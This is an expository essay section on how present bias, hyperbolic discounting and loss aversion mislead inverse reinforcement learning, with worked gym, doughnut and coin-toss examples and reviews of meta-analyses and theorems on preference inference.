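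The economist Robert Strotz published this result in 1955. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) start from it and ask what behaviour can reveal about people whose preferences do reverse.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) summarises a well-known justification for hyperbolic discounting, which may otherwise look like a plain mistake. A promised reward may fall through, and the person doesn't know how high the risk is. If the risk is constant over time and the person averages over its possible values, the resulting discount function can be exactly 1/(1 + kt).

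This justifies the curve but not the reversal. Someone who has waited 30 days and still has the offer has learned that the risk is probably low. If they started with k = 1, they should now discount with k = 1/31, which makes tomorrow's $110 worth $106.56 today, so they would keep to their plan and wait. A reversal happens only if the person starts again with k = 1 every day, as if each day brought a new and unknown risk.

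### Joining a gym and not going

In Skalse and Abate's main example, a person can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, or go home, with a reward of 0. A member can then exercise, with a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, with a reward of 30. Or the member can go home for 0. With k = 1, the first three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the value of exercising depends on when the person considers it:

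Before joining: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

After joining: −16 + 30/2 = −1

The person's choice depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute person carries out the original plan, so they join and exercise. A naive person follows the plan that currently looks best and doesn't foresee changing their mind, so they join and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't exercise, and since paying the fee for nothing is worth −1, they never join. Skalse and Abate show that the three definitions coincide for an exponential discounter.

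Suppose an observer assumes that the person discounts consistently, with γ = 0.9. The observer knows that exercise itself has a value of −16 and wants to infer the values of paying the fee and being fit. The resolute person's behavior fits this assumption, because a consistent person with the same rewards would also join and exercise. But a consistent person would join and go home only if they enjoyed paying fees, and would stay away from the gym if being fit meant little to them.

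In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the naive person joins 73% of the time, and both the naive and the sophisticated person exercise 27% of the time once they have joined. The observer infers from the 27% that exercising is worth 1 unit less than going home, so −16 + 0.9x = −1, and x, the value of being fit, is 16.7 units. A consistent person with these rewards wouldn't expect to exercise, so the only reason left for joining is the fee itself.

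| | True reward | Inferred from the naive person | Inferred from the sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the fee | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Being fit | 30 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

An assistant that relied on the naive person's inferred rewards would have them join and then not exercise, which is the worst of the three possible outcomes by the person's own judgment before joining. An assistant that relied on the sophisticated person's inferred rewards would recommend not joining. If the person would on reflection use γ = 0.9, joining and exercising is worth 8.9 units, not joining 0, and joining without exercising −1. Tossing a coin at each decision gives about 2 units on average. Both inferences are therefore catastrophic in this example, because both lead to worse results than chance.

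### How large present bias is

The gym example uses very steep discounting. Many economists measure present bias in real people with convex time budgets, in which participants divide money or work between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. If someone allocates more money to the earlier date, or more work to the later one, when the earlier date is today than when both dates are in the future, their b is below 1.

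Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles. They estimated the overall average at 0.95. The average for money was 0.98, which they couldn't distinguish from 1 (no bias), and the average for tedious work was 0.88. They also found signs that researchers were more likely to report results that showed present bias, especially in the studies of work. Most of their corrections for this left the average for money close to 1 and raised the average for work to between 0.90 and 0.93, but one correction left no clear bias for either.

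Money may be a poor way to measure present bias because people don't have to spend it on the day they receive it. Someone with savings can buy lunch today whether a payment arrives now or next month. With work, the unpleasantness comes while the person is doing it. *Working over Time*, by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, compares the two in companion studies and reports very little inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more in choices about when to work.

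A newer and larger synthesis, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), found a stronger bias. It used 86 studies and estimated b at 0.94 for money and 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86) for everything else. The bias was weaker for work than for rewards such as real consumption. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, covers 130 studies and estimates an overall average of 0.95 to 0.99 after correcting for selective reporting. The thesis found evidence of selective reporting in studies of work, while Cheung and colleagues found none for non-monetary rewards, so the 0.75 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

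Experiments may also understate present bias if they carry out only one of a participant's choices, drawn at random. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence of a choice was certain.

With these averages, we can estimate when present bias matters. Suppose a task costs c units of effort when it is done and brings v units of benefit later, and γ is close to 1. A person planning ahead wants to do it if v is larger than c. When the time comes, they do it only if bv is larger than c, so they change their minds only about tasks whose benefit lies between c and c/b. That is up to 5% above the cost when b = 0.95 and up to 33% when b = 0.75. In the gym example, where the benefit is nearly twice the cost, b would have to be below 0.53 for the person to change their mind.

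An observer who ignores the bias underestimates every delayed reward by the factor b. A person who skips one worthwhile task loses less than (1 − b)v, or a quarter of the benefit when b = 0.75. For an average person, then, the mistake is usually distorting but not catastrophic. It matters more for habits, because the same nearly balanced choice comes up every day, and an assistant that has misjudged it will repeat the mistake each time.

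### Inferring tastes, beliefs and discounting together

If present bias varies so much, an observer can't just assume an average value. Evans and colleagues instead had the observer infer the discounting along with the preferences. Their observer starts with a range of possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about opening hours, how noisily they choose, whether they discount hyperbolically and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated about it. It then calculates how probable the observed route is for each person and raises the probability of those more likely to take it.

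In one scene, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so her route suggests that she is naive, not that she wanted doughnuts all along. Suppose that k = 1, that a doughnut is worth 6 units, that she starts three steps from the shop, and that the café is one step beyond it. At the start, the doughnut counts as 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the café only if it is worth more than 7.5 units. At the shop door, the doughnut counts as 6 and the café as half its value, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than 12. The observer can conclude that she values the café at between 7.5 and 12 units, which is more than the doughnut but less than twice as much.

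A sophisticated person with similar tastes takes a detour to avoid the doughnut shop. The detour also puts limits on how much they value the café. If they valued it much more, they could have walked past the shop without giving in, and if they valued it much less, they would have gone straight for a doughnut.

Both scenes have other explanations. Alice may not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, and the person who took the detour may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same routes. The 120 participants who had first seen the person choose the café on other days gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 participants, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.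 The observer's top three explanations matched theirs. Temptation scored lower because it explains the route only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

This shows that people find the method's conclusions natural, but not that the conclusions are true, because nobody had measured a real walker's tastes. The agreement is also weaker than it looks in the test with three outings, where the observer and 54% of people favoured the café. The paper's 7-point margin of error is only one standard error for 50 participants. The usual 95% margin is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split.

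### Why the right discount function may not be enough

Skalse and Abate prove that the observer may not be able to work out what the person would choose if they discounted consistently. This is true even if the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts, whether the person is naive or sophisticated, and how noisily they choose.

They prove this in two versions, both for tasks that are sure to end within a fixed number of steps. Theorem 8 applies to every discount function that isn't exponential. For each one, there is an environment where, whatever the true reward function, another reward function leads to exactly the same behaviour but to different best policies under consistent discounting. Theorem 9 extends this to nearly all environments. It requires only that the person's actions affect the chance of reaching some later situation, and that the share of a reward's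 value the person keeps over the first step of delay differs from the consistent discounter's γ. That share is 1/(1 + k) for a hyperbolic discounter and bγ for a present-biased one, so any present bias meets the second condition if the consistent discounter has the same γ as the person.

The gym shows how this happens. Consider two people, both with k = 1, whose rewards differ as follows.

| | First person | Second person |
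|---|---|---|
| Paying the fee | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Leaving the gym without exercising | 0 | −30 |
| Being fit | 30 | 30 |
| Value of joining and exercising, seen before joining | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising compared with leaving, seen after joining | −1 | −1 |
| Value of joining and exercising with γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −3.1 |

The second person gets 15 units more from paying the fee and 30 units less from whatever they do at the gym. With k = 1, a loss of 30 one step away counts as 15, so the changes cancel and the two people behave identically, whether both are naive or both are sophisticated. If they discounted consistently, with γ = 0.9, the later loss would count as 27 and the changes would not cancel. The first person should then join and exercise, and the second should stay at home. An observer who has seen only their actual behaviour can't tell which of them needs encouragement.

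The second person's rewards are odd, because few people enjoy paying fees and dread being in a gym. As with a wrong discount factor, the problem shrinks once the observer can rule out such rewards. Suppose the observer knows that the fee is worth −1 and going home is worth 0, and wants to find the value E of exercising and the value F of being fit. A naive person's two decisions give two equations:

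After joining: E + F/2 = −1

Before joining: −1 + E/2 + F/3 = 1

The only solution is E = −16 and F = 30, which are the true values. The person's inconsistency helps here because they weigh the same two rewards differently at two moments.

A sophisticated person reveals less because they expect to go home after joining, so their decision whether to join depends only on the fee and gives no second equation. The observer is left with E + F/2 = −1, which also holds for someone who mildly dislikes exercise (E = −1) and gets nothing from being fit (F = 0). So even with the right model and a known fee, the observer can't tell whether a sophisticated person who avoids the gym wants to be fit.

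### Evidence that separates bias from taste

Economists have faced this problem for decades in dynamic discrete choice, a field that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with IRL and conclude that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics and face the same ambiguity about rewards. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices alone don't generally reveal how people discount future rewards. One solution is to find something that changes later rewards without changing present ones.

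For example, a gym could offer its members a treat worth 1 unit for exercising and vary when they receive it. Suppose the log-odds of exercising, which the Boltzmann model ties directly to value, rise by 1 if the treat comes at once, by 0.675 if it comes one step later and by 0.608 if it comes two steps later. The last two figures differ only by a factor of γ, so γ = 0.608/0.675 = 0.9. The first two differ by a factor of bγ, so b = 0.675/0.9 = 0.75. Convex time budgets rely on the same kind of variation. The treat has to be something people consume when they get it, for the same reason that money is a poor measure of present bias.

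Without such variation, even obvious procrastination is weak evidence of present bias. Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack (2021) studied people who must finish a task before a deadline and whose net benefit from finishing varies at random from day to day. People become more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, with or without present bias. For any values of b and γ, some distribution of daily benefits explains the completion times exactly. Someone who files their taxes on the last evening may be present-biased, or may have been waiting for a free afternoon.

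Watching the same person in several environments can also help, as it can with other ambiguities in the reward. *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Nofshin, 2025) describes this as a way to tell a myopic person from one who cares little about the goal.

Commitment provides a different kind of evidence. A consistent person has no reason to pay for fewer options, because they can follow their plan without restricting themselves. Someone who pays a trainer to get them out of bed, or who gives a friend their cigarettes, expects to want something later that they don't want now. In *Working over Time*, people who showed more present bias in their choices about work were more likely to want a binding commitment.

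In the gym example, commitment provides the missing equation for the sophisticated person. Suppose the gym offers a contract that forces members to exercise. Before joining, the sophisticated person values this contract at −1 + E/2 + F/3 = 1 unit, so they would pay up to 1 unit on top of the fee. An observer who sees how often they accept the contract at different prices can work out this value and then use it to find that E = −16 and F = 30.

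But the observer can't treat a refusal as evidence of consistency, because a naive person already expects to exercise and so sees no point in paying for the contract.

### Clicks, doughnuts and harmful help

Companies that recommend videos or posts usually have much more data on what people click and how long they stay than on what they would have chosen in advance. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models a platform that tries only to serve its users but judges what they want by their engagement. An impulsive part of the user can keep scrolling after a more reflective part would have stopped, so more engagement can mean either that the content is better or that it is harder to leave.

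Suppose one more clip gives 3 units of pleasure now and causes 4 units of tiredness tomorrow. With b = 0.7 and γ near 1, the clip is worth 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 units at the moment of choice, so the user tends to watch it. On reflection, it is worth 3 − 4 = −1. A platform that treats the click as a preference gets the sign wrong and offers more similar clips. The value b = 0.7 is within the range Cheung and colleagues give for non-monetary rewards.

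*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* tested in simulation whether help based on standard inference is harmful. It uses the dual-system model from psychology, in which an automatic system 1 proposes an action and a deliberate system 2 can overrule it. A doughnut gives system 1 a utility of 1 and system 2 a utility of −1, while a kale smoothie gives them 0 and 1. Overruling lowers system 2's utility by ψ times the utility system 1 gives up, so the person chooses kale only if 1 − ψ ≥ −1, or ψ ≤ 2.

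If the person chooses today what to eat tomorrow, both systems discount the outcome, but system 1 discounts it more. The value of ψ below which the person chooses kale then rises from 2 to 2γ₂/γ₁, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors of the two systems. With the paper's values of 0.6 and 0.99, this limit is 3.3, so a person with ψ = 3 eats a doughnut today and orders kale for tomorrow. Unlike hyperbolic discounting, this model explains the reversal with two different reward functions.

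The simulated person, with ψ = 5, then walked around a grid containing both snacks. The observer saw 50 walks from every starting square and knew the true discount factors. Standard IRL still concluded that the person liked doughnuts, because they ate the doughnut when they started close to it. An assistant using this conclusion to choose between giving the person a doughnut and giving them nothing would give them the doughnut, which is worth −1 to system 2.

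An observer with the right dual-system model found that only system 1 liked doughnuts. The paper distinguishes a system 1 that foresees being overruled later from one that doesn't. An observer who wrongly assumed that system 1 lacked this foresight made the same mistake as standard IRL, but one who wrongly assumed that it had foresight still ranked the preferences correctly. The conclusion that the help is harmful depends on the paper's assumption that system 2's rewards are what the person really wants.

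### When an exponential model is good enough

A system can sometimes ignore hyperbolic discounting if it already knows the person's goal. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) considers an app that encourages someone to do physical therapy. The person can reach a goal worth 1 unit or settle for a nearer distraction, such as television, that is worth less. At each step the app can send a reminder that makes the person temporarily more far-sighted. The app has to predict when the person would otherwise give up.

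The app can safely use exponential discounting with

γ = 1/(1 + k)

Hyperbolic discounting is steepest over the first step, where a reward keeps 1/(1 + k) of its value. An exponential model that applies this rate at every step therefore never overestimates the person's patience. Moore and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where the app assumes its reminders are fully effective, an app using this model always sends a reminder when the person needs one.

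Suppose a person with k = 1 has a goal three steps away and a distraction available immediately. The goal's discounted value is 0.25 for the person and 0.5³ = 0.125 in the app's model. If the distraction is worth 0.4, the person would choose it, as the model predicts, and the app sends a reminder. If the distraction is worth 0.2, the app still sends a reminder, but the person would have pursued the goal without it. With γ = 0.9, the model would value the goal at 0.73, and the app would fail to send the reminder needed in the first case. The authors consider a missed reminder worse than an unnecessary one, so erring toward extra reminders does little harm.

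They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated problems in which the app had to learn how actions lead from one situation to another. The exponential model did better than one that used the person's true hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's valuations more accurately, but was more sensitive to errors in what the app had learned and missed more of the reminders that mattered. When the app started with a correct model of the environment, the hyperbolic model matched the best possible performance.

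The results don't carry over directly to preference inference, because the app was given the goal and its value, all the people were simulated, and the model left out preference reversals. Moore and colleagues leave open whether some exponential discount factor would also be good enough for inferring rewards.

The gym example suggests a partial answer. With k = 1, the formula gives γ = 0.5, the same weight that a member gives to the benefits of exercise one step later. An observer who uses γ = 0.5 and knows that exercise costs 16 correctly infers from the sophisticated person's choices that being fit is worth 30. From the naive person's choices, the observer still infers that paying the fee is worth +1, because no exponential model allows for someone who wrongly expects to exercise. The discount factor that best explains a person's choices may also be the wrong one for helping them. An assistant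 that also used γ = 0.5 to give advice would tell the sophisticated person to stay at home and the naive person to join without exercising.

### Which preference should count

Even if an assistant knew all the rewards, it would still need to decide whether the person should exercise. The person says yes before joining and no afterwards, though their reward function is the same both times. Skalse and Abate note that there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

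Many economists give priority to the long-run view, which removes the present bias by setting b to 1 and keeps γ. The main argument is that the person agrees with this view about every decision except the one immediately in front of them, and often regrets departing from it. Counting only system 2 in the dual-system model gives a similar result. The long-run view is easy to apply to the present-bias form, but the hyperbolic formula has no γ, so someone has to choose one. The choice matters in the gym example, where exercising is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.59.

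A resolute person follows the original plan. This needs no new discount factor, but it gives special weight to the moment when planning began, and the same person might have made a different plan if they had started a month earlier.

It can also be reasonable to favor the preference a person has at the moment of action. Someone standing in the gym has to make the effort, and may know better than they did when planning how unpleasant it is. Someone who always plans to give up desserts and never does may misjudge, when planning, how much they enjoy them. An assistant that always followed the plan would make this person's life more disciplined, but possibly worse overall.

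The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious standard, which ranks one option above another only when the person's choices never conflict about the two. It ranks joining the gym and then going home below staying at home in the first place, since nobody in the example would choose joining and going home over staying at home. It therefore rules out the advice an observer would draw from the naive person's behaviour. But it doesn't settle whether the person should exercise, because the person's own choices conflict on that question.

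An assistant could also offer a binding contract in advance and let the person decide whether to accept it. This respects people who know their own weaknesses and want help with them, but it doesn't help the naive person, who turns the contract down, pays the ordinary fee and goes home.

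## Loss aversion: when losses count for more than gains

Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that would win them $150 or lose them $100. The bet pays $25 on average, and they could easily afford to lose $100. Psychologists explain refusals like this by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The person's choice then depends on both what they end up with and the level from which they count gains and losses. An observer who ignores that level will misread the refusal as evidence of how much the person values money.

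### Prospect theory's value function

Loss aversion is the best-known part of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. In this theory, people don't evaluate their total wealth. They count each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they have now, and a value function turns it into a felt value. In a slightly simplified version of the form that Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) give in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, the function is

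v(x) = u(x) for a gain of x

v(−x) = −λ · u(x) for a loss of x

The loss-aversion coefficient λ is 1 for someone who weighs gains and losses equally. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that λ = 2.25 and u(x) = x^0.88. With these numbers, winning $100 has a felt value of 58 and losing $100 has a felt value of −129. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar counts for slightly less than the last, so winning $200 feels only 1.84 times as good as winning $100.

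Prospect theory also includes probability weighting, in which people treat small chances as larger than they are. Someone who treats a 1% chance as 5% would pay up to $50 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000, although the expected loss is $10. The same person would rather have a 1% chance of winning $1,000 than a certain $40. An observer who ignores the weighting would overestimate both how much the person fears losing $1,000 and how much they want to win it.

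The original theory applied these weights to each probability separately, so it could predict that a person would prefer a gamble that was plainly worse than another. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes how cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, avoids this by sorting the outcomes and weighting the chance of doing at least as well as each one.

Ordinary risk aversion, unlike loss aversion, arises because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the utility curve flattens as wealth grows. But over small amounts, the curve is almost straight. Someone with $10,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth will risk $100 on a coin toss if they could win just over $101. Someone with λ = 2 and no curvature would need a possible win of $200. If the stake were only $1, the first person would need to win barely more than $1, but the second would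 still need $2.

### Where λ drops out and where it doesn't

λ has no effect when every outcome is a sure gain. If every outcome is a sure loss, λ multiplies all the felt values equally, so their ranking stays the same. In the Boltzmann model, a loss-averse person choosing among losses behaves as though their β were λ times higher, and an observer who overlooks loss aversion misjudges only the scale of the person's preferences.

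The error in scale starts to matter when the observer combines choices among gains with separate choices among losses. With λ = 2, every loss looks twice as large as it should relative to the gains. An assistant that relied on these values would refuse to give up 1 unit to gain 1.9.

A single option can also contain both a loss and a gain. Suppose option X gives −1 and then +2, and option Y gives 0.5 for certain. Without discounting, X has the higher total, 1. But with λ = 2.5, X feels like −2.5 + 2 = −0.5, so a person with β = 1 picks Y 73% of the time. The observer then infers that X is worth 1 unit less than Y, or −0.5.

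The observer misjudges either the gain or the loss in X, depending on which value they already know. If they know that the gain is worth 2, they infer that the loss is worth −2.5, and if they know that the loss is worth −1, they infer that the gain is worth only 0.5. The second error also affects choices that involve no losses. For example, an assistant that relied on this estimate would choose a sure reward of 1 for the person over this gain, even though the gain is worth 2. These inferences are errors only if loss aversion is a mistake, and some people may simply mind losses more.

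The coin toss at the start works the same way. With λ = 2 and no curvature, its felt value is (150 − 2 × 100)/2 = −25, while its average payoff is +25. The observer therefore concludes that the bet is worth −25 to the person when it is actually worth +25. For 50-50 bets, λ reverses the sign of the value only when the possible gain is larger than the possible loss but less than λ times as large.

*Human irrationality* models the bias by applying a value function to the reward at each step, and notes that this is equivalent to giving an unbiased person a different reward function. By Skalse and Abate's criterion, an observer with enough data infers the rewards as the person feels them, not the true rewards. If the true rewards of three outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, a λ of 2 turns them into −2, 0 and 1, which are a STARC distance of about 0.09 from the true rewards. No λ raises the distance above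 0.26 in this example. Loss aversion never reverses the ranking of two single outcomes, because the value function always rises, but it can reverse the ranking of options whose gains and losses have to be added up.

The curve of the value function can distort totals even without losses. *Human irrationality* simulated this bias with u(r) = ln(1 + r), which makes a single reward of 3 feel exactly as good as two rewards of 1, even though those total only 2. It was the only bias in the simulations that never made behaviour more informative.

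### How large λ is

The figure of 2.25 comes from a study of 25 graduate students, who weren't paid according to their choices. Researchers in finance were still using it in simulations almost 30 years later. Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates from 150 articles. The median was 1.69 and the mean 1.97, and almost 94% of the estimates were above 1. The published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), reports a mean of 1.955 after allowing for differences in the estimates' precision, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10.

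Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, estimated λ at only 1.31. They included only published experiments with available raw data on gambles that mixed gains and losses, which left 19 estimates, and fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them. This is a much narrower base, but fitting one version removes a serious source of confusion, because values of λ from different versions aren't always comparable. If the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, measuring money in cents instead of dollars changes a person's λ from 2 to 1.26, even though their choices stay the same.

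The difference between the two averages is large for an observer. If λ = 1.955 and a 50–50 bet has a possible loss of $100, the observer misreads a refusal whenever the possible win is between $100 and $195. Refusing such a bet costs the person up to $48 on average. If λ = 1.31, the range ends at $131 and the largest average cost is about $16.

Some critics doubt that there is a general bias to correct. Gal and Rucker (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and concluded that losses don't, on balance, tend to have more impact than gains. Gal later called loss aversion "essentially a fallacy" in a Scientific American article, *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, and argued that price rises have no more effect on what consumers buy than price cuts do. Simonson and Kivetz (2018) replied in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*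 that Gal and Rucker's conclusion was overstated, although they thought the overall message worthwhile.

*Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) was a larger reply, with five samples totalling 17,720 people. In one sample, 360 recent car buyers accepted or rejected coin tosses that would win them €6 or lose them between €2 and €7. Older people were more loss-averse, and people with more knowledge or experience of a subject were less so, but there was loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience. Mrkva and colleagues argue that if loss aversion came from attachment to the status quo, experience should have increased it.

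The group's way of measuring λ may have inflated it. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, examined one of the group's tasks, in which people could win $100 or lose $10, $25, $50 or $100. The group divided the gain by the smallest loss a person refused to risk, so someone who refused every bet got a λ of 10. No loss was larger than the gain, so the task had no bets that only a gain-seeking person would accept. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that random answers would give an average λ of 3.47.

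They first repeated the original tasks and again found loss aversion. Showing the small bets in random order, instead of in order of rising losses, reduced the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32. They then made the losses symmetric around the gain, so that each bet offered a $6 gain against a loss of $4, $5, $6, $7 or $8. Now 50.7% of people accepted the bet with a $6 loss, and the average λ was 0.92. Across five such studies with 2,001 people, λ was 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for losses around $100.

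These bets were hypothetical, and people may take more risks with imaginary money. But the results suggest that an observer shouldn't assume a λ of 2.25 for everyone. Assuming λ = 1 may do little harm for choices that involve a few dollars, but an observer who assumed it at $100 would already misjudge many people.

### Explaining small refusals by curved utility

Economists traditionally explain why people refuse favourable bets by saying that extra money adds less utility as wealth grows. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, shows that this explanation leads to absurd conclusions about large bets. An observer who knows nothing about reference points can still try to use it.

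Take someone who refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, whatever their wealth. Let d be the average value to them of each of the last ten dollars they own. If they refuse the bet because of curved utility, the next 11 dollars together can't be worth more than the last ten:

value of the next $11 ≤ 10d

The next 11 dollars are therefore worth on average at most 10/11 of d each. If the person had those 11 dollars, they would still refuse the same bet, so the 11 dollars after that are worth at most 10/11 as much as the previous 11. This repeats with every further $11. By the 220th dollar, an extra dollar is worth at most 15% of d, and by the 880th, at most 1/2000 of d.

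Adding up all the blocks of $11 gives a limit on the value of any prize, however large:

11d × (10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …) = 110d

The same reasoning works downwards. Each block of $11 that the person loses is worth at least a tenth more than the one above it, so losing $99 costs at least

11d × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸) = 149d

Someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any amount of money. Likewise, someone who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 would have to refuse to risk $1,000 at even odds for any sum. Both results assume only that utility rises with wealth and never becomes steeper.

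Rabin also considers people who refuse small bets only below a certain level of wealth. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever they have less than $350,000. Above that level, we assume only that their utility doesn't become steeper. If they have $340,000, they would still refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

Loss aversion explains why people refuse small bets without implying these consequences. Someone with λ = 1.2 and no curvature refuses a 50–50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11, because the loss feels like $12, but accepts any 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain more than $120.

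An assistant that manages someone's money can go badly wrong if it fits a curved utility function to their refusals of small bets. If the person always refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, the assistant would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a million. This is catastrophic in the sense used here, because deciding at random whether to accept would serve the person far better. A simpler model that treats every dollar as equally valuable would mispredict the person's choice on the small bet but make the right choice on the large one.

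### When the reference point moves

Even an observer who knows λ may not know what the person counts as a loss. Suppose a salesperson with λ = 2 and no curvature chooses between a guaranteed bonus of $1,000 and a scheme that pays $900 or $1,150 with equal chances. Their choice depends on what they compare the money with.

| Reference point | Felt value of the certain bonus | Felt value of the scheme | Choice |
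|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the bonus is a surprise | 1,000 | 1,025 | Scheme |
| $1,000, because they were counting on it | 0 | −25 | Certain bonus |
| $1,150, because they got that last year | −300 | −250 | Scheme |

The amounts are the same each time, so an observer who assumes a fixed reward function for money sees the salesperson take the risk, avoid it and take it again. If the choices came from three accounts, the observer would probably conclude that the accounts belonged to different people. If they came from one account, the observer would treat at least one choice as a random error, though the salesperson made none.

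Inferring the reference point along with the rewards creates the opposite problem, because an unconstrained reference point can explain too much. The observer needs separate evidence of what the person expected, such as last year's bonus. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), a reply to Gal and Rucker's paper of nearly the same title, suggests that even this may be too simple, because people may use several reference points at once.

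Owning something can also move the reference point. In the endowment effect, people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Mrkva and colleagues measured this by offering the car buyers a metal model car. Each person stated the prices at which they would buy it and, in another part of the interview, the prices at which they would sell it if they owned it. The researchers calculated λ as the selling price divided by the buying price.

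Suppose someone would pay at most €4 for the model but, once they owned it, would sell it for no less than €8. An observer would infer a value of €4 from purchases alone and €8 from sales alone. If an assistant then compared the model with a toy boat worth €6 to the same person, it would recommend the boat if it had learned from purchases and the model if it had learned from sales.

It isn't certain that loss aversion causes this gap. Zeif and Yechiam found only a weak correlation between the endowment effect and λ for risky bets, and the endowment effect appeared even where people weren't loss-averse about money. Buyers may be wary of a bad deal, or sellers may think first about what they like in the object. An observer therefore can't safely measure someone's λ from their prices and use it to correct their choices about risk. (Loss aversion is also one explanation of why people stick with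 defaults.)

### Checking the score too often

Whether a person faces a loss at all can depend on how often they add up their results. Take someone with λ = 2.5 and no curvature who can bet on a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. A single toss feels like 0.5 × 200 − 2.5 × 0.5 × 100 = −25, so they refuse. If they can toss twice and look only at the total, they have a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200:

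0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 2.5 × 0.25 × 200 = +25

Loss-averse people may accept two coin-toss bets together, though they would refuse each one separately, because a win on one toss can cancel a loss on the other before they feel it.

With 100 tosses, the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing anything is about 1 in 2,300. Rabin takes this example from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose colleague refused a single bet of this kind. Under curved utility, anyone who would refuse one toss at every level of wealth across a wide enough range must also refuse all 100. Rabin notes that in experiments, people were more willing to accept such a series of bets when they saw the combined odds more clearly.

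In 1995, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler used the same idea to explain why investors demand so much higher returns from shares than from safer investments. Shares often fall over a year but usually rise over decades. A loss-averse investor who adds up gains and losses every year therefore sees many losses, even if they won't need the money until they retire. Benartzi and Thaler call this myopic loss aversion. As Rabin explains, investors with plausible loss aversion and a horizon of about a year would demand the extra return that puzzled economists.

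An observer who assumes that a loss-averse investor cares only about their wealth at retirement will infer an extreme dislike of risk. Two investors with the same tastes will also seem to want different things if one checks their account every week and the other every five years. An assistant that treated the first investor's caution as a true preference would keep their pension out of shares. An assistant that recognised the cause could instead show them their results less often and see whether they still chose the safer fund.

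The same question arises in inverse reinforcement learning, because the observer must decide how to divide behaviour into steps. The person in the earlier example rejected X because they felt its −1 and +2 separately. If they had counted the two together as a gain of 1, they would have preferred X to Y. A human model that applies λ at every step therefore predicts more caution if the observer divides the same task into shorter steps.

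### Human models that allow for risk

Anirudha Majumdar, Sumeet Singh and their colleagues extended inverse reinforcement learning to people who are cautious about risk. They assume that a person judges options by a coherent risk metric, which is the worst expected result over a set of possible probabilities. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes two versions of this approach, in which the observer either knows the person's rewards and infers only their attitude to risk, or infers both.

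This kind of caution can look like loss aversion. Suppose someone treats the unfavourable side of a coin toss as though it had a two-thirds chance. They value the bet on +$150 or −$100 at 150/3 − 200/3 ≈ −$17, and they refuse any even bet whose prize is less than twice the possible loss, as someone with λ = 2 would. Rabin's absurd conclusions don't apply to them, because they accept any even bet with a large enough prize.

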